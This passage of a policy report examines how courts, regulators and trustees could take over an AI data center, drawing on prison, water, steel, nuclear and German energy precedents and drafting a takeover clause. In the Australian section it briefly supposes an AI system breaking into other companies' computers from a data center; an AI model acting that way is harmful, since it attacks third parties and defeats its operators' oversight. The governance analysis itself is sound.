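
The Supreme Court's opinion in *Brown v. Plata* (2011) reports the number of deaths that medical reviewers judged preventable or possibly preventable: 66 in 2006, 68 in 2007, 66 in 2008 and 46 in 2009. By this measure, the receivership achieved almost nothing in its first three years and then began to improve care.

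Part of the trouble was that the prisons held about twice as many people as the state had designed them for. Kelso complained that this overcrowding made it very hard to hire and keep competent doctors. He controlled the clinics but couldn't release prisoners. A separate panel of three judges had to order the state to reduce crowding, and the Supreme Court upheld its order in 2011. A data center receiver with power over the operator but not the chips could have a similar problem.

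In 2015, the receiver running medical care in California's prisons began returning it to the state, starting with Folsom State Prison. The receiver handed back each prison's care once the prison showed that it could provide adequate care, and the state had regained control at about half the prisons by 2020. The receivership was still in place in 2025, nineteen years after it began. Returning sites one at a time would also suit an operator with several data centers, because the company could regain its best-run site before the others were ready.

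### The water system in Jackson, Mississippi

Jackson's water system is a closer parallel to a data center because it has customers, bills and machinery that must keep running. The federal government and the state sued the city in 2012 for discharging raw sewage into local waterways. The city agreed to reforms but struggled to carry them out. In 2022 its main water treatment plant failed almost completely, and more than 150,000 people had no safe drinking water for weeks.

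The federal government sued again, and the city agreed to give up control. On November 29, 2022, Judge Henry Wingate appointed an interim third-party manager over the water system and the city's billing department, according to *Jackson's Water System* (2023), a financial plan that his order required. The manager, an engineer named Ted Henifin, runs the system through an organization called JXN Water and can hire staff and sign contracts. A federal grant paid to set up his office.

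Henifin hired the engineering company Jacobs to run the water plants, so he did not need to recruit a whole workforce himself. This was probably the quickest way to get experienced people, but the contract lasts until September 2034, which means whoever takes over from Henifin will inherit Jacobs as the contractor.

Henifin gave the judge the following figures in *The Consolidated Report of Activities for the quarter ended March 31, 2026* (Henifin, 2026). The 2023 production figure is calculated from the 26.2% reduction he reported.

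| Measure | Earlier | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Water produced per day | About 50 million gallons (early 2023) | 37 million gallons |
| Estimated share of water lost | More than 65% (October 2023) | About 50% |
| Share of billed money collected | 60% (late 2023) | 86% |
| Money received per month | $3.9 million (late 2023) | $7.0 million |

The fall in production is good news, because much of the water the plants pumped had been leaking away. Pressure at customers' meters rose even as production fell. JXN Water issued no citywide boil-water notices that quarter, but it issued 128 local ones, mostly because of repairs. On average, each affected about 36 connections for three or four days.

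The manager reported these numbers himself, and he has an interest in looking successful. But he also reported that JXN Water had no cash reserves, owed two contractors $27 million and, three years after the takeover, could not pay to fix two places where sewage was overflowing illegally.

Money has been the biggest difficulty. About $150 million in federal subsidies kept the system running for several years. They had run out by February 2026, when JXN Water was losing $1.2 million a month, according to the *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi. JXN Water had already told bondholders' representatives that it had no money for a $5 million payment due in December 2025, and JXN Water (2026) reported that the city, which no longer controlled the system, agreed to make the payment to avoid a default.

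In February, Judge Wingate, who described the court as acting "in a CEO capacity", raised water rates over the city's objections, taking a typical monthly bill from $76 to $84.88. Mississippi Free Press' *Jackson City Council wants water system back under local control* reports that city council members had told Henifin to collect more of the unpaid bills first. The judge answered that finding and billing the people who paid nothing would cost money. Many of them had no meter, and some had no account.

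JXN Water conceded in that dispute that it had forecast too much revenue and relied too heavily on federal subsidies. The judge wrote that he had not yet decided whether JXN Water had used the $150 million properly, and he promised a forensic review. Because such a review comes after the money is spent, a data center order could require an independent audit every quarter from the start.

Even with the judge's support, JXN Water has not always been able to collect debts. According to Magnolia Tribune, it has repaired more than 5,000 leaks but lost court battles to shut off water to apartment complexes that owed it hundreds of thousands of dollars. Shutting off the water would have harmed tenants as well as their landlords. A data center receiver might face a milder version of this problem if a customer whose machines ran a hospital's software stopped paying.

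Nobody has settled who should run the water system next. In 2026 the state legislature created a nine-member regional authority to take over, but Jackson's mayor alone chooses only three of its members. The city objected that it would have too little say over a system whose debts it still owes. In June Judge Wingate let most of the appointments go ahead but barred the authority from taking any control unless he decides otherwise, according to Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate calls newly created Metro Jackson Water Authority "an unexecuted contingency"* (2026).

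JXN Water then proposed that the city sell the system to whatever authority comes next for $121 million, the amount needed to pay off its debt. It also asked for rate increases of 10%, 9% and 8% over the next three years, according to Rozier's *Receiver in charge of turning around Jackson’s water system* (2026). Together these come to about 29%, compared with the 3% a year, or about 9% in total, that it had expected to need a year earlier.

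JXN Water's October 2026 transition plan recommends that a public authority take over the water system, according to Howell's *JXN Water releases water system transition plan* (2026). JXN Water expects to leave in 2027. Some council members want the city to run the system again, while others admit that the city isn't ready. Five years would be short compared with the receivership of California's prisons, and the water service is clearly better than it was in 2022. But the manager has still not found a way to fund the service without large price rises.

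### The remediation manager at Rikers Island

Judges can also appoint someone with less than full control. Detainees at Rikers Island, New York City's main jail complex, brought a class action over violence by officers that led to a settlement in 2015. Under the settlement, the court appointed a monitor, Steve Martin, to report on the city's progress. Conditions remained dangerous, and in November 2024 Judge Laura Taylor Swain held the city in contempt for the second time, for violating 18 provisions of her orders, according to Law360's *Judge Taps Ex-CIA, Corrections Pro To Clean Up NYC's Rikers*.

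Judge Swain rejected the city's proposal to give its own correction commissioner more power, but she also declined to appoint a receiver with sweeping powers. In May 2025 she decided on a "remediation manager", who would report to her and could take all necessary action to end violations of detainees' rights, according to New England Public Media's *Former Vermont corrections commissioner appointed to oversee Rikers Island jail* (2026). In January 2026 she gave the job to Nicholas Deml, a former CIA officer who had run Vermont's prisons.

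Deml's authority goes beyond the commissioner's, and the judge has indicated that she could take the jails away from the city entirely if he fails, according to El Diario NY's *Nombran a nuevo gerente de remediación de Rikers Island* (2026). The commissioner still runs the department day to day. Judge Swain gave Deml and the city 21 days to report on his pay, staff and budget, and let them do so confidentially, which made it hard for the public to tell what the arrangement would cost.

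Stanley Richards, a former Rikers prisoner who became commissioner in February, at first promised to cooperate with Deml. "Our goals are not different," he said, according to AP's *New York’s new jails boss once served time in a cell block* (2026). But on September 1, his chief of staff told the department's leaders to brief Richards before sharing any idea or work with Deml or the monitor. Another instruction required minutes of every conversation with the court's teams. The monitor learned of these rules only from an anonymous tip, according to Kost's *NYC jail reform seemed on track* (2026).

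The department put the note-taking rule on hold the next day. In response, Judge Swain reminded the department that the monitor was entitled to speak to any employee privately and that Deml had unlimited access. Kost quotes Margo Schlanger, a law professor and former monitor, who said that a monitor gets an edited view if everything goes through the commissioner. At a data center, the engineers who know what is running may still report to managers who would rather hide it. The order should let the engineers speak to the receiver privately and protect them from punishment for doing so.

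It is too early to say whether Deml has made the jails safer. Fifteen people died in the department's custody in 2025, the year before he started. Kost's *Mamdani names re-entry specialist as chair of Rikers oversight board* (2026) says that about eight months after his appointment, the monitor reported that the department "remains in a state of crisis". More than ten years of federal oversight had not fixed the jails, so eight months may be too short a time to judge him.

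The city also intends to close the jails that Deml is trying to repair. City law requires them to close by 2027, a deadline Mayor Zohran Mamdani has called practically impossible. The city published its plan for closing them on November 20, 2026, according to NPR's *New York City unveils a bold plan to move its jails* (2026). Deml has to make the jails safe until they close, but the city has less reason to pay for long-lasting repairs.

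### Nursing homes under state law

Nursing homes are a better legal model for a data center than California, Jackson or New York City, which are all governments. Most nursing homes are private businesses that need a license, and their residents can't easily move out if the state shuts the building.

Several states have receivership statutes for nursing homes. Under Illinois's Nursing Home Care Act, the state health department can ask a court for a receiver if it has revoked the home's license, if the home plans to close without having found places for its residents, or if the owner can't or won't deal with an emergency. The department can also place a monitor in the home. Federal law separately allows temporary management of homes that take Medicare or Medicaid patients.

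Two details of the Illinois statute would be worth copying. The state can issue a license that lasts only as long as the receivership, so the receiver can operate the home lawfully after the owner has lost its license. The receiver can also avoid a lease or loan if the rent or interest is unreasonable, or if the landlord or lender is an affiliate of the owner. This stops an owner from taking more money out of the home as its landlord. At the example facility the landlord is independent, so it would keep its rent as long as the rent was reasonable.

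States have used receivers for many nursing homes at once. In 2018 Skyline Healthcare, which had expanded quickly across the country, ran short of money for wages and food. Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota turned to receivers for dozens of its homes. Some later found new operators, and others closed.

Good evidence on how residents fare in receivership is hard to find. A useful study would compare these homes with equally bad homes that the state closed or left alone, but this would be difficult because states tend to appoint receivers for the homes in the worst trouble. The Illinois statute shows that a legislature can write a workable procedure for licensed private businesses, but not that the procedure leaves residents better off.

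### Receivers and bankruptcy at computing sites

No US court appears to have put a receiver in charge of a working AI data center. The nearest precedents, mostly bankruptcies, come from cryptocurrency mining, which also fills buildings with specialized chips that use a lot of electricity.

The closest precedent is probably Giga Watt, a Washington State company that housed cryptocurrency mining machines, many of them owned by its customers. It filed for bankruptcy in November 2018. Two months later the court transferred control from its managers to a trustee, Mark Waldron. (A bankruptcy trustee does much the same job as a receiver, unlike a trustee who exercises an owner's votes.) In 2020 Waldron sold some of the mining business to a subsidiary of Mechanical Technology, a listed company. The case is better evidence that an outsider can sell a computing business than that an outsider can keep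 one running for its customers.

Giga Watt was also unusual because a company's managers normally stay in place under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which protects the company from its creditors while it reorganizes. The court replaces the managers only for a good reason, such as fraud or gross mismanagement. Core Scientific, a large Bitcoin miner, filed for Chapter 11 in December 2022 and ran its data centers under its own management until it emerged from bankruptcy in January 2024. Poolin, another mining company, proposed selling two Texas sites in bankruptcy in 2026. A sale like this can bring in a better operator, but its main purpose is to raise money for creditors.

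An operator could also use Chapter 11 to undo a receivership. Once it files, the receiver must normally return the property unless the bankruptcy court makes an exception. The manager of Mount Acadia, the San Diego company, tried this. According to Mondaq, the bankruptcy court dismissed the case because the order appointing the receiver had suspended his authority, so only the receiver could file on the company's behalf.

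A licensing authority should therefore ask for the same wording in its own order. The wording would not give complete protection, because the ruling depended partly on California company law and creditors can sometimes force a company into bankruptcy without its managers' help.

### What a judge could do at the example facility

If an operator paid its fines but kept breaking the rules, the authority could sue it in federal court. The judge could first order the operator to admit inspectors, stop a named job and preserve its records. If the operator disobeyed, the judge could appoint a receiver with all the powers of its directors and managers. The order could require those directors and managers to hand over passwords and administrator accounts, and the judge could jail anyone who refused. The receiver could then collect the tenants' payments and use them to pay the staff, the landlord and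 the chip owner.

The control software raises a more technical problem because the operator manages it partly from another state. Under a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 754, a receiver can control property in other federal districts but must file papers in each one within ten days of the appointment or lose control of the property there. It is less obvious where an administrator account is located than where a building is, so a careful receiver would file in every district where the operator has staff or servers.

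Although the landlord, the chip owner and the tenants have broken no rule, a judge could order them not to interfere with the receiver, and might temporarily stop the lenders from seizing the chips. These orders would be at the judge's discretion, whereas a bank receiver automatically gets a 90-day freeze on most contracts. If the main tenant's contract let it leave, the judge would need a good reason to make it stay.

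A judge also has no budget to fund a receivership. Jackson's manager had federal subsidies and customers who could not do without water, and he still ran short of money. The example facility's receiver would depend on the tenants' rent, which could disappear within months. A judge could not issue the operating license either, so the licensing authority would have to give the receiver a temporary one, as Illinois can for a nursing home.

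Finally, a contested case is slow. Fourteen months passed between Judge Swain's second contempt finding and Deml's appointment, which is most of the time between the two chip deliveries at Oracle's Texas sites. Jackson got its manager within months of the water crisis because the city agreed. A data center operator is unlikely to agree once a dispute has begun, so the authority should ask for its consent earlier. Commercial mortgages often include the borrower's consent to a receiver in case of default, and an operating license could include the operator's consent in case of a serious breach. The judge would still have to decide whether such a breach had occurred, but the operator would find it harder to argue that a receiver was too drastic a remedy.

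## Regulators and ministers who take possession and operate

A court may need more than a year to install a receiver at a data center whose operator resists. A legislature can shorten this delay by letting a regulator or minister take possession of a facility and run it without asking a judge first. Congress did so for nuclear plants in 1954, and the British Parliament passed such a law for steelworks in a single day in 2025. An Australian law grants part of this power over data centers.

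### Nuclear plants that lose their licenses

The closest model for a data center law is section 188 of the Atomic Energy Act, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code. This two-sentence section covers a plant that has lost its license but that the public still needs. The "Commission" in the act was originally the Atomic Energy Commission, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over its licensing work in 1975.

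The power applies only after the Commission has revoked a license. Section 186 of the act allows the Commission to revoke a license if the company made a false statement in its application, failed to run the plant as the license requires, or broke any of the Commission's regulations. The Commission must normally give the company written notice and a chance to comply first, unless the breach was willful or the public interest requires faster action.

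The Commission must then find that "the public convenience and necessity" or its own production program requires the plant to keep operating. The quoted phrase comes from utility law, where regulators have long used it to decide whether the public needs a new railroad or power line. In 1954, during the Cold War, the production program made plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, and section 188 let the Commission keep any licensed plant that the program depended on.

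Next, the Commission must consult the state or federal agency with jurisdiction over the plant, such as a state utility commission, but doesn't need its agreement. The Commission may then order "that possession be taken of and such facility be operated" for as long as the need lasts, or until a new license takes effect. There is no maximum period. The government must pay just compensation for using the plant, and anyone whose interest is affected can ask for a hearing on the payment.

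In cases of extreme importance to national defense or to public health and safety, Section 186 also lets the Commission enter a plant and operate it before any of the usual hearings or court review.

Section 108, codified as *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency*, gives the Commission a separate power. Once Congress declares a war or national emergency, the Commission can suspend licenses and operate any licensed plant if it finds this necessary for defense and security, even when the owner has done nothing wrong. The government must pay for any damage its operation causes, whereas under section 188 it pays for the use of the plant.

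The Commission has probably never been able to use section 108. Congress last declared war in 1942, twelve years before it passed the act, and since then presidents rather than Congress have declared national emergencies.

It is unclear whether the Commission has ever used section 188. In two of its best-known disputes with plant owners, it kept reactors shut and left the owners in charge. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC kept the plant's undamaged second reactor shut until 1985. In 1987 it shut Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, because operators were sleeping on duty. The owner replaced the plant's managers and restarted it two years later. In both cases other power plants could supply the electricity, so the NRC had little need to run a reactor itself.

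### British Steel and the law passed in a day

The steelworks at Scunthorpe, in northern England, has Britain's last two working blast furnaces. Jingye, a Chinese industrial group, had owned its operator, British Steel, since 2020. In March 2025 Jingye said the company was losing £700,000 a day, turned down £500 million of state aid for cleaner furnaces, and began consulting workers on closure, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026). On March 31 officials learned that the company was canceling raw material orders or sending the cargo elsewhere. Only days' worth of stock remained above the minimum level, and a blast furnace that cools down is difficult and expensive to restart.

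Three days earlier, officials had advised ministers not to intervene. They had neither the budget nor the legal power to do so. David Bickerton, the official in charge of the government's steel program, described the options in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026): do nothing, pay for raw materials for three months, buy the company by agreement, nationalize it, or rely on existing law. After taking the Attorney General's advice, officials concluded that no existing law would work. The government then offered to pay for Jingye's raw materials, with limits on selling assets and sending cash abroad, but Jingye rejected the offer.

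The UK Parliament passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* in a single day, Saturday, April 12. A minister can use it if a steel company's equipment in England has gone out of use, or is at risk of doing so, and the minister considers that keeping it in use is in the public interest. The company need not have broken any rule. A data center law might need a similar trigger, because an operator could respond to an enforcement action by abandoning the site.

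The act works in two stages. First, the minister gives the company and its directors written directions, which can require them to run equipment in a certain way, sign contracts, hire staff, appoint officers or make payments. The minister can also order them not to start insolvency proceedings. In an American receivership, by contrast, an operator may be able to regain control of its property by filing for Chapter 11.

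If the company disobeys, or the minister thinks it might, the minister can do anything with the equipment that the company could. Officials can enter by force, make management decisions and lend the company money. Their actions legally count as the company's own, so a contract the minister signs binds British Steel. The government can recover its expenses from the company or from other companies in the same group.

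The minister can also require help from anyone on the premises and from anyone who has dealings with the equipment or the company. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. People who obey are protected from lawsuits over what they did. At the example facility, a rule this broad would cover the landlord, the chip owner and the software suppliers as well as the operator's employees.

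The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* criticizes the act for containing "disguised legislation", because ministers can use its powers without parliamentary scrutiny. The objection has some merit, since Parliament had one day to consider a law that lets a minister direct a private company's managers under threat of prison. The law has no expiry date, though the industry minister promised to repeal it as soon as possible.

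### Who ran the steelworks

Officials and advisers from the accounting firm EY reached Scunthorpe on the evening of April 12. The government barred Jingye's representatives from the site and cut off their access to the company's accounts. Two days later British Steel announced an interim chief executive and an interim chief commercial officer. By April 22 it had secured just enough supplies to keep both furnaces going. On April 25 it had one day's worth of iron ore pellets above the minimum level, and the next ship arrived on April 30.

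Bickerton told the committee that "we did not take control of the company", since the minister could only give instructions to keep the furnaces running. This may be legally correct, because Jingye still owned every share. But Jingye could not enter the works, see the accounts or choose the managers, so it had lost practical control. By the end of January 2026 the government had issued 17 sets of instructions.

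When the government took over British Steel, nearly all the people it needed to make steel already worked there. The company had 3,683 permanent employees on the day of the takeover and 4,052 nine months later. The official site management team had only ten positions, and one of its leaders was on loan from UK Government Investments, the body that manages the state's stakes in companies. EY provided the equivalent of 26 full-time staff at first and about 15 by January, who advised the managers but made no management decisions. EY already knew the company well because it had managed British Steel during its insolvency in 2019.

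The workers had good reason to cooperate. Jingye was about to close the furnaces, and Charlotte Brumpton-Childs, a union official who used to work at Scunthorpe, told the committee that 600 to 700 people had come to the unions within about four hours to ask how to save their jobs. By contrast, engineers at an AI data center could probably find other work quickly, perhaps with the same operator at another site, and some might see the takeover as the threat to their jobs.

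Even with its workforce in place, British Steel had 203 critical jobs to fill, including chief operating officer and head of human resources. Production fell short of the plan almost every week up to the end of January 2026, and separate breakdowns stopped both furnaces for long periods in December. The National Audit Office attributes part of this to old equipment and years of poor maintenance, which new managers could not fix quickly. By late May 2025 the company had recorded 9.83 safety incidents per million hours worked that year, against an industry average of 5.54. That rate includes months under Jingye, so it reflects the condition of the works more than the quality of the takeover.

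### What British Steel has cost

From April 12, 2025, to January 31, 2026, the government spent £377 million. Nearly all of it, £359 million, went to British Steel. The company spent £209 million on raw materials, £57 million on staff, £32 million on energy and most of the rest on other operating costs. Only about £1 million went into investment. Advisers cost a further £15 million.

The payments to British Steel averaged £1.2 million a day, well above the £700,000 a day that Jingye had reported losing. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the government also had to rebuild stocks that Jingye had run down. Still, an owner's stated losses may be a poor guide to what a takeover will cost.

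The government had paid the company about £484 million by May 14, 2026, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2026), and £555 million by June 18. Before the takeover, officials had estimated that in a "reasonable worst case" closing British Steel could cost the local economy up to £802 million in lost output over five years, and up to 10,000 jobs. In 14 months the government had spent the equivalent of more than two-thirds of that £802 million and had not yet made the company viable. This comparison does not settle whether the rescue was worth it, because the estimate was a worst case and public spending is not the same thing as lost output.

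None of this money came from a dedicated budget. The Treasury approved each payment separately, and the business department has to find savings elsewhere. British Steel formally owes the money back, but there is no repayment schedule, and the National Audit Office saw no sign that the company would be able to repay it.

The arrangement lasted 15 months. Parliament's second law, the *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026*, received royal assent on July 15, and the government took ownership of British Steel within a day. A minister told the House of Commons that an independent valuer would decide what Jingye should receive, and that the amount "could be nil" (Hansard, *British Steel*, 2026). Jingye complained of "almost zero compensation" and reserved the right to seek international arbitration, according to The Indian Express' *Why has the UK brought British Steel back into public ownership?*

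In September the Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026) put the continuing cost at £1.3 million a day. The committee welcomed the rescue but warned that the government still had no credible plan to make the company financially sustainable.

The government could not easily hand British Steel back to Jingye, because Jingye had wanted to close the furnaces and the steelmaker was still losing money. A data center with paying tenants would be easier to return or sell. But if the tenants left during the takeover, the government would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

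### Australia's three powers

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers data storage and processing, as well as sectors such as energy and water. A data center counts as critical under the act if it mainly serves governments or handles important business data for other critical infrastructure. A site that only trains models for a private AI developer may not qualify.

In 2021 the Australian Parliament added Part 3A, which deals with serious cyberattacks. The home affairs minister can use it if an incident affects a critical asset, there is a material risk of serious harm to the country's stability, defense or security, and no existing regulatory system offers a practical and effective response. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *Responding to Serious Cyber Security Incidents* (2022) outlines three measures, any of which the minister can then authorize. More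 intrusive measures must meet stricter additional conditions.

| Measure | What happens | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Information-gathering direction | The company must hand over information | The information is likely to help the response |
| Action direction | The company must do, or stop doing, a specified thing | The company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps, and the direction is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible |
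| Intervention request | The Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency, acts on the company's computers itself | The same conditions apply, directions to the company would not be enough, and the prime minister and defense minister agree |

Under an intervention request, the agency's staff can copy, change or delete data, install programs and disconnect machines. An authorization lasts at most 20 days, although the minister can issue another. The government must report afterwards to a parliamentary committee on intelligence and security, as the law firm Lander & Rogers explains. The Australian Parliament's *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* exempted these decisions from the country's main judicial review statute, so companies challenging them would have to rely on the narrower grounds that the constitution protects.

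It is unclear whether the government has ever used the intervention power. In 2023 Clare O'Neil, then home affairs minister, complained that the law had been useless during the previous year's large cyberattacks, when hackers stole customer data. Australia amended the law in 2024, adding provisions on data storage systems that hold business-critical data and on managing the consequences of incidents (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024).

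This law would help most with the narrow stop, where the authority wants to end one dangerous job and leave the other customers alone. If an AI system were breaking into other companies' computers from an Australian data center, an action direction could require the operator to shut that system down, and government specialists could do it if the operator refused. Unlike the NRC, the Signals Directorate employs people who work on computer systems every day. But its task would be to end an incident within a few weeks. The act doesn't authorize it to run the data center as a business, collecting rent and scheduling customers' work until a new operator arrives. An operator may also quietly break its license conditions without causing a cyber incident.

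### Rewriting section 188 for a data center

A direct translation of section 188 is easy to write:

> If the Authority has revoked an operator's license and finds that the public interest requires the data center to keep operating, it may, after consulting other regulators, take possession of the data center and operate it until the need ends or a new license takes effect. The Authority shall pay just compensation for the use of the data center.

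The consultation clause needs little change. The authority would consult the utility regulator and any agency that relies on the site, and in an emergency it could do so after acting. The compensation clause needs a source of money, because a promise to pay would not cover immediate expenses such as the first month's electricity bill.

Taking possession is harder because the regulator needs authority over the owner, who may not be the operator. Section 101 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a license to possess a reactor as well as to use it, so the Commission has authority over the owner even if another company runs the plant. At the example facility only the operator has a license, so the authority could not take possession of the building or the chips. A compute license should therefore also bind the landlord and the chip owner.

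A reactor's control room is at the plant, but some of the example facility's controls are in another state. The law would therefore have to define the data center to include administrator accounts, encryption keys, software licenses and customer records, wherever the operator keeps them.

Requiring the authority to revoke the license first would warn the operator that a takeover was coming. The faster route in section 186 would be a better starting point, though the authority should have to justify the takeover at a hearing soon afterwards.

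The "public convenience and necessity" standard is also too broad for a data center. A reactor makes one product, which benefits every customer in the same way. In the example facility, one customer might be running a hospital's software while the main tenant is training a model, and the authority wants to stop that training. A single finding that the site should keep operating would cover both. The authority should decide which work may continue.

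A data center version of the provision should omit the reference to the Commission's production program. An equivalent clause would let the authority take over a data center because it wanted the chips for its own projects. This would give the authority a reason to revoke licenses, since it could gain computing power by doing so.

The biggest gap in section 188 is that it doesn't identify anyone to run the plant. This mattered less in 1954, when the Atomic Energy Commission owned large nuclear sites and hired industrial companies to run them, including General Electric at Hanford and DuPont at Savannah River. It could have asked one of those companies for help. When Congress split the agency in 1974, the NRC received the power to take over a plant but not the production sites or their contractors.

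The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each reactor operator for a particular facility, so even experienced operators cannot simply move to another plant. The Commission also could not always count on a plant's existing staff to be good enough. In 1980, a year after Three Mile Island, Congress ordered it to prepare a plan for improving their technical ability, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

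The authority would be in a weaker position than the NRC, because nobody licenses data center engineers, so it would have no list of qualified people. It could copy the British duty to assist, which would help with passwords and handover meetings. But it could not use that duty to keep engineers at work for months, since they could resign and the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude. The license would have to provide for replacements in advance.

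A redrafted clause could read as follows:

> The Authority may take over a data center if its operator has lost its license, willfully disobeyed a final order, locked out inspectors or abandoned the site, and if closing it would seriously harm people who depend on it. The operator may demand a hearing within seven days of the takeover. The Authority shall list the work that may continue and may not use the machines for its own projects. The takeover covers the building, the power supply, the chips, the control software and every account, key and record that a new operator needs. The landlord, the chip owner and the operator must accept this in writing before the Authority grants a license. A standby operator, named in the license and paid in advance by the license holders, shall run the site. Once a year it must show the Authority that it can do so without the operator's help. Employees and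 suppliers must give reasonable help with the handover. Nobody is liable for obeying the Authority's instructions. The takeover ends after 180 days, but a court may extend it once, for another 180 days, if a sale or return is close. The Authority shall pay running costs and just compensation from a fund to which all license holders contribute.

The seven-day and 180-day limits are guesses. A shorter takeover might not leave time to find a buyer, while a longer one would give customers and officials more time to get used to it. The court would also need a plan for day 361, because closing the site then would cause the harm that the takeover was meant to prevent.

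The fourth paragraph would be the hardest to satisfy. The companies best able to act as standby operator are mostly competitors of the operator or its tenants, and the annual test would give them some access to a rival's systems. They might refuse, or charge a great deal. But the authority would find this out before it granted the license, when it could still delay the data center's opening.

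## Trustees who hold the owner's voting and management rights

A standby operator has to bring its own engineers, and the companies best able to do the job may refuse. Trusteeship avoids much of this problem because the existing company keeps running the site and only its leadership changes. The trustee votes the owner's shares or gets a direct right to appoint and dismiss managers.

### How a trustee takes control

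In most companies the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint the chief executive. Once a court or minister has transferred the shareholders' voting rights to a trustee, the trustee can replace the directors by shareholders' resolution. The new directors tell the banks whose signatures to accept and decide whether to keep the chief executive.

When a trustee takes over the owner's voting and management rights, the company remains the same legal person and keeps its property, leases and licenses. A receiver on site is more disruptive, because suppliers have to deal with a new person whose powers come from a court order, and the appointment may let them end their contracts. Some contracts also let a customer leave after a change of control, which could include a transfer of votes, so a trustee would need to check for such clauses first.

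The United States already uses a version of trusteeship for defense contractors. If a foreign company owns a contractor that handles classified information, the Defense Department may require a voting trust or proxy agreement, under which US citizens with security clearances exercise most of the owner's rights. The owner still benefits from the profits and can keep a say over major decisions such as a merger or bankruptcy filing. Owners agree because the contractor would otherwise lose its classified work. A licensing authority could offer a similar bargain, in which the owner agrees in advance to give up its votes after a serious breach.

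Trusteeship is weakest when a company depends on its parent. The trustee's votes give control of the company and its subsidiaries, but not of a parent that supplies the software, raw materials or money. European governments and courts have faced this problem several times since 2022.

### Gazprom Germania

Gazprom Germania, the German subsidiary of Russia's state-controlled gas company Gazprom, traded gas and controlled Germany's largest gas storage site. At the end of March 2022, Gazprom announced that it was giving up the subsidiary, and an obscure Russian firm that had acquired control ordered its liquidation. The firm did not have the approval that German law requires for acquiring critical infrastructure.

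On April 4, 2022, Germany's economy ministry made the Federal Network Agency, the country's energy and telecommunications regulator, trustee of Gazprom Germania under the Foreign Trade and Payments Act. The agency received all shareholder voting rights and the power to dismiss managers. The case resembles what a licensing authority would face, because the government acted partly in response to a broken rule and the owner was trying to shut the business down.

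Gazprom Germania kept operating, but in May Russia imposed sanctions on it and cut off its gas. The company then had to buy replacement gas at crisis prices to fulfill existing contracts. KfW, Germany's state development bank, provided a loan of nearly €10 billion and later raised the limit to €13.8 billion. In November, after about seven months of trusteeship, the government nationalized the company, which it had renamed Securing Energy for Europe (SEFE).

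In December 2022 the European Commission approved €6.3 billion of new capital for SEFE. This overlaps with the loan because Germany converted debt into shares, so adding the two would overstate the cost. The final cost also depends on how much SEFE repays and what its shares sell for. The Commission required Germany to cut its stake to no more than 25% plus one share by the end of 2028.

### Rosneft Deutschland

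Rosneft Deutschland belongs to the Russian state oil company Rosneft and accounts for about 13% of Germany's oil refining capacity. It holds stakes in three refineries, including PCK Schwedt, which supplies most of Berlin's fuel. Business partners began to abandon the company after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to *Fiduciary management of Rosneft Deutschland GmbH and RN Refining & Marketing GmbH*, published by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur). In September 2022 the economy ministry made the agency trustee over Rosneft Deutschland and a sister company.

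This time the ministry used section 17 of the Energy Security Act, which allows a trusteeship when a critical energy company may fail to do its job and this threatens supply, even if the company has broken no law. The agency appointed an additional managing director at Rosneft Deutschland within days and sent business partners, banks and customers a letter of comfort, a written assurance meant to keep them dealing with the company. The refinery workers could keep the same employer. The trusteeship probably reduced disruption, because partners had more reason to fear the owner than the trustee.

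Each order lasted six months, and the ministry could renew it as often as energy security required. The sixth renewal ran to March 10, 2026, according to OSW's *Germany* (2025). Rosneft sued, calling the trusteeship an expropriation, but a court in Leipzig rejected its case in spring 2023, Harici reported.

In principle, the frequent renewals protected the owner from an open-ended takeover, but they left customers unsure who would control the company in six months. UNN's *EU to allow Berlin long-term control over Rosneft's German assets* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says this uncertainty hurt Schwedt in particular. In February 2026 the German government replaced the temporary orders with an indefinite trusteeship under a new section of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act. Rosneft keeps its shares but cannot vote them while the trusteeship lasts. Germany designed this arrangement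 to avoid expropriation and the lawsuits that might follow.

Rosneft's continued ownership still left its German companies at risk of sanctions. When the United States imposed sanctions on Rosneft in October 2025, it gave the German companies only a temporary exemption. The following January, Schwedt's managers privately warned the government that the sanctions were hurting business and threatening fuel supplies. The United States made the exemption indefinite on March 5, 2026, a week after Germany changed the legal basis of the trusteeship (Kędzierski, *The indefinite derogation of Rosneft’s German assets from US sanctions*, 2026). The companies also needed the trusteeship in order to avoid EU sanctions (Volksstimme, *Treuhandverwaltung für Rosneft Deutschland verlängert*).

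A public total for what the Rosneft trusteeship has cost the state is hard to find. In 2022 the government announced more than €1 billion of aid over several years for Schwedt and other sites in eastern Germany, but that money was meant to help the region give up Russian oil, so it doesn't measure the trustee's expenses. Germany does not seem to have needed anything like the rescue loan for Gazprom Germania, perhaps because a refinery can buy crude from another supplier and pass much of the price on to customers.

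The trusteeship has now lasted more than four years and, like the conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, has no fixed end. The six-month limit did not prevent this, because the government could renew each order and later change the law. Rosneft sued over the indefinite trusteeship too, but that case is on hold, according to *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026).

### The two interventions at Nexperia

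The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia is the main example of what happens when someone takes control of half of an integrated technology company. It makes simple chips for cars and other products and ships more than 110 billion parts a year. Its factories in Germany and Britain produce silicon wafers, which workers in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut, package and test. Each half needs the other, or a substitute for it, to supply customers.

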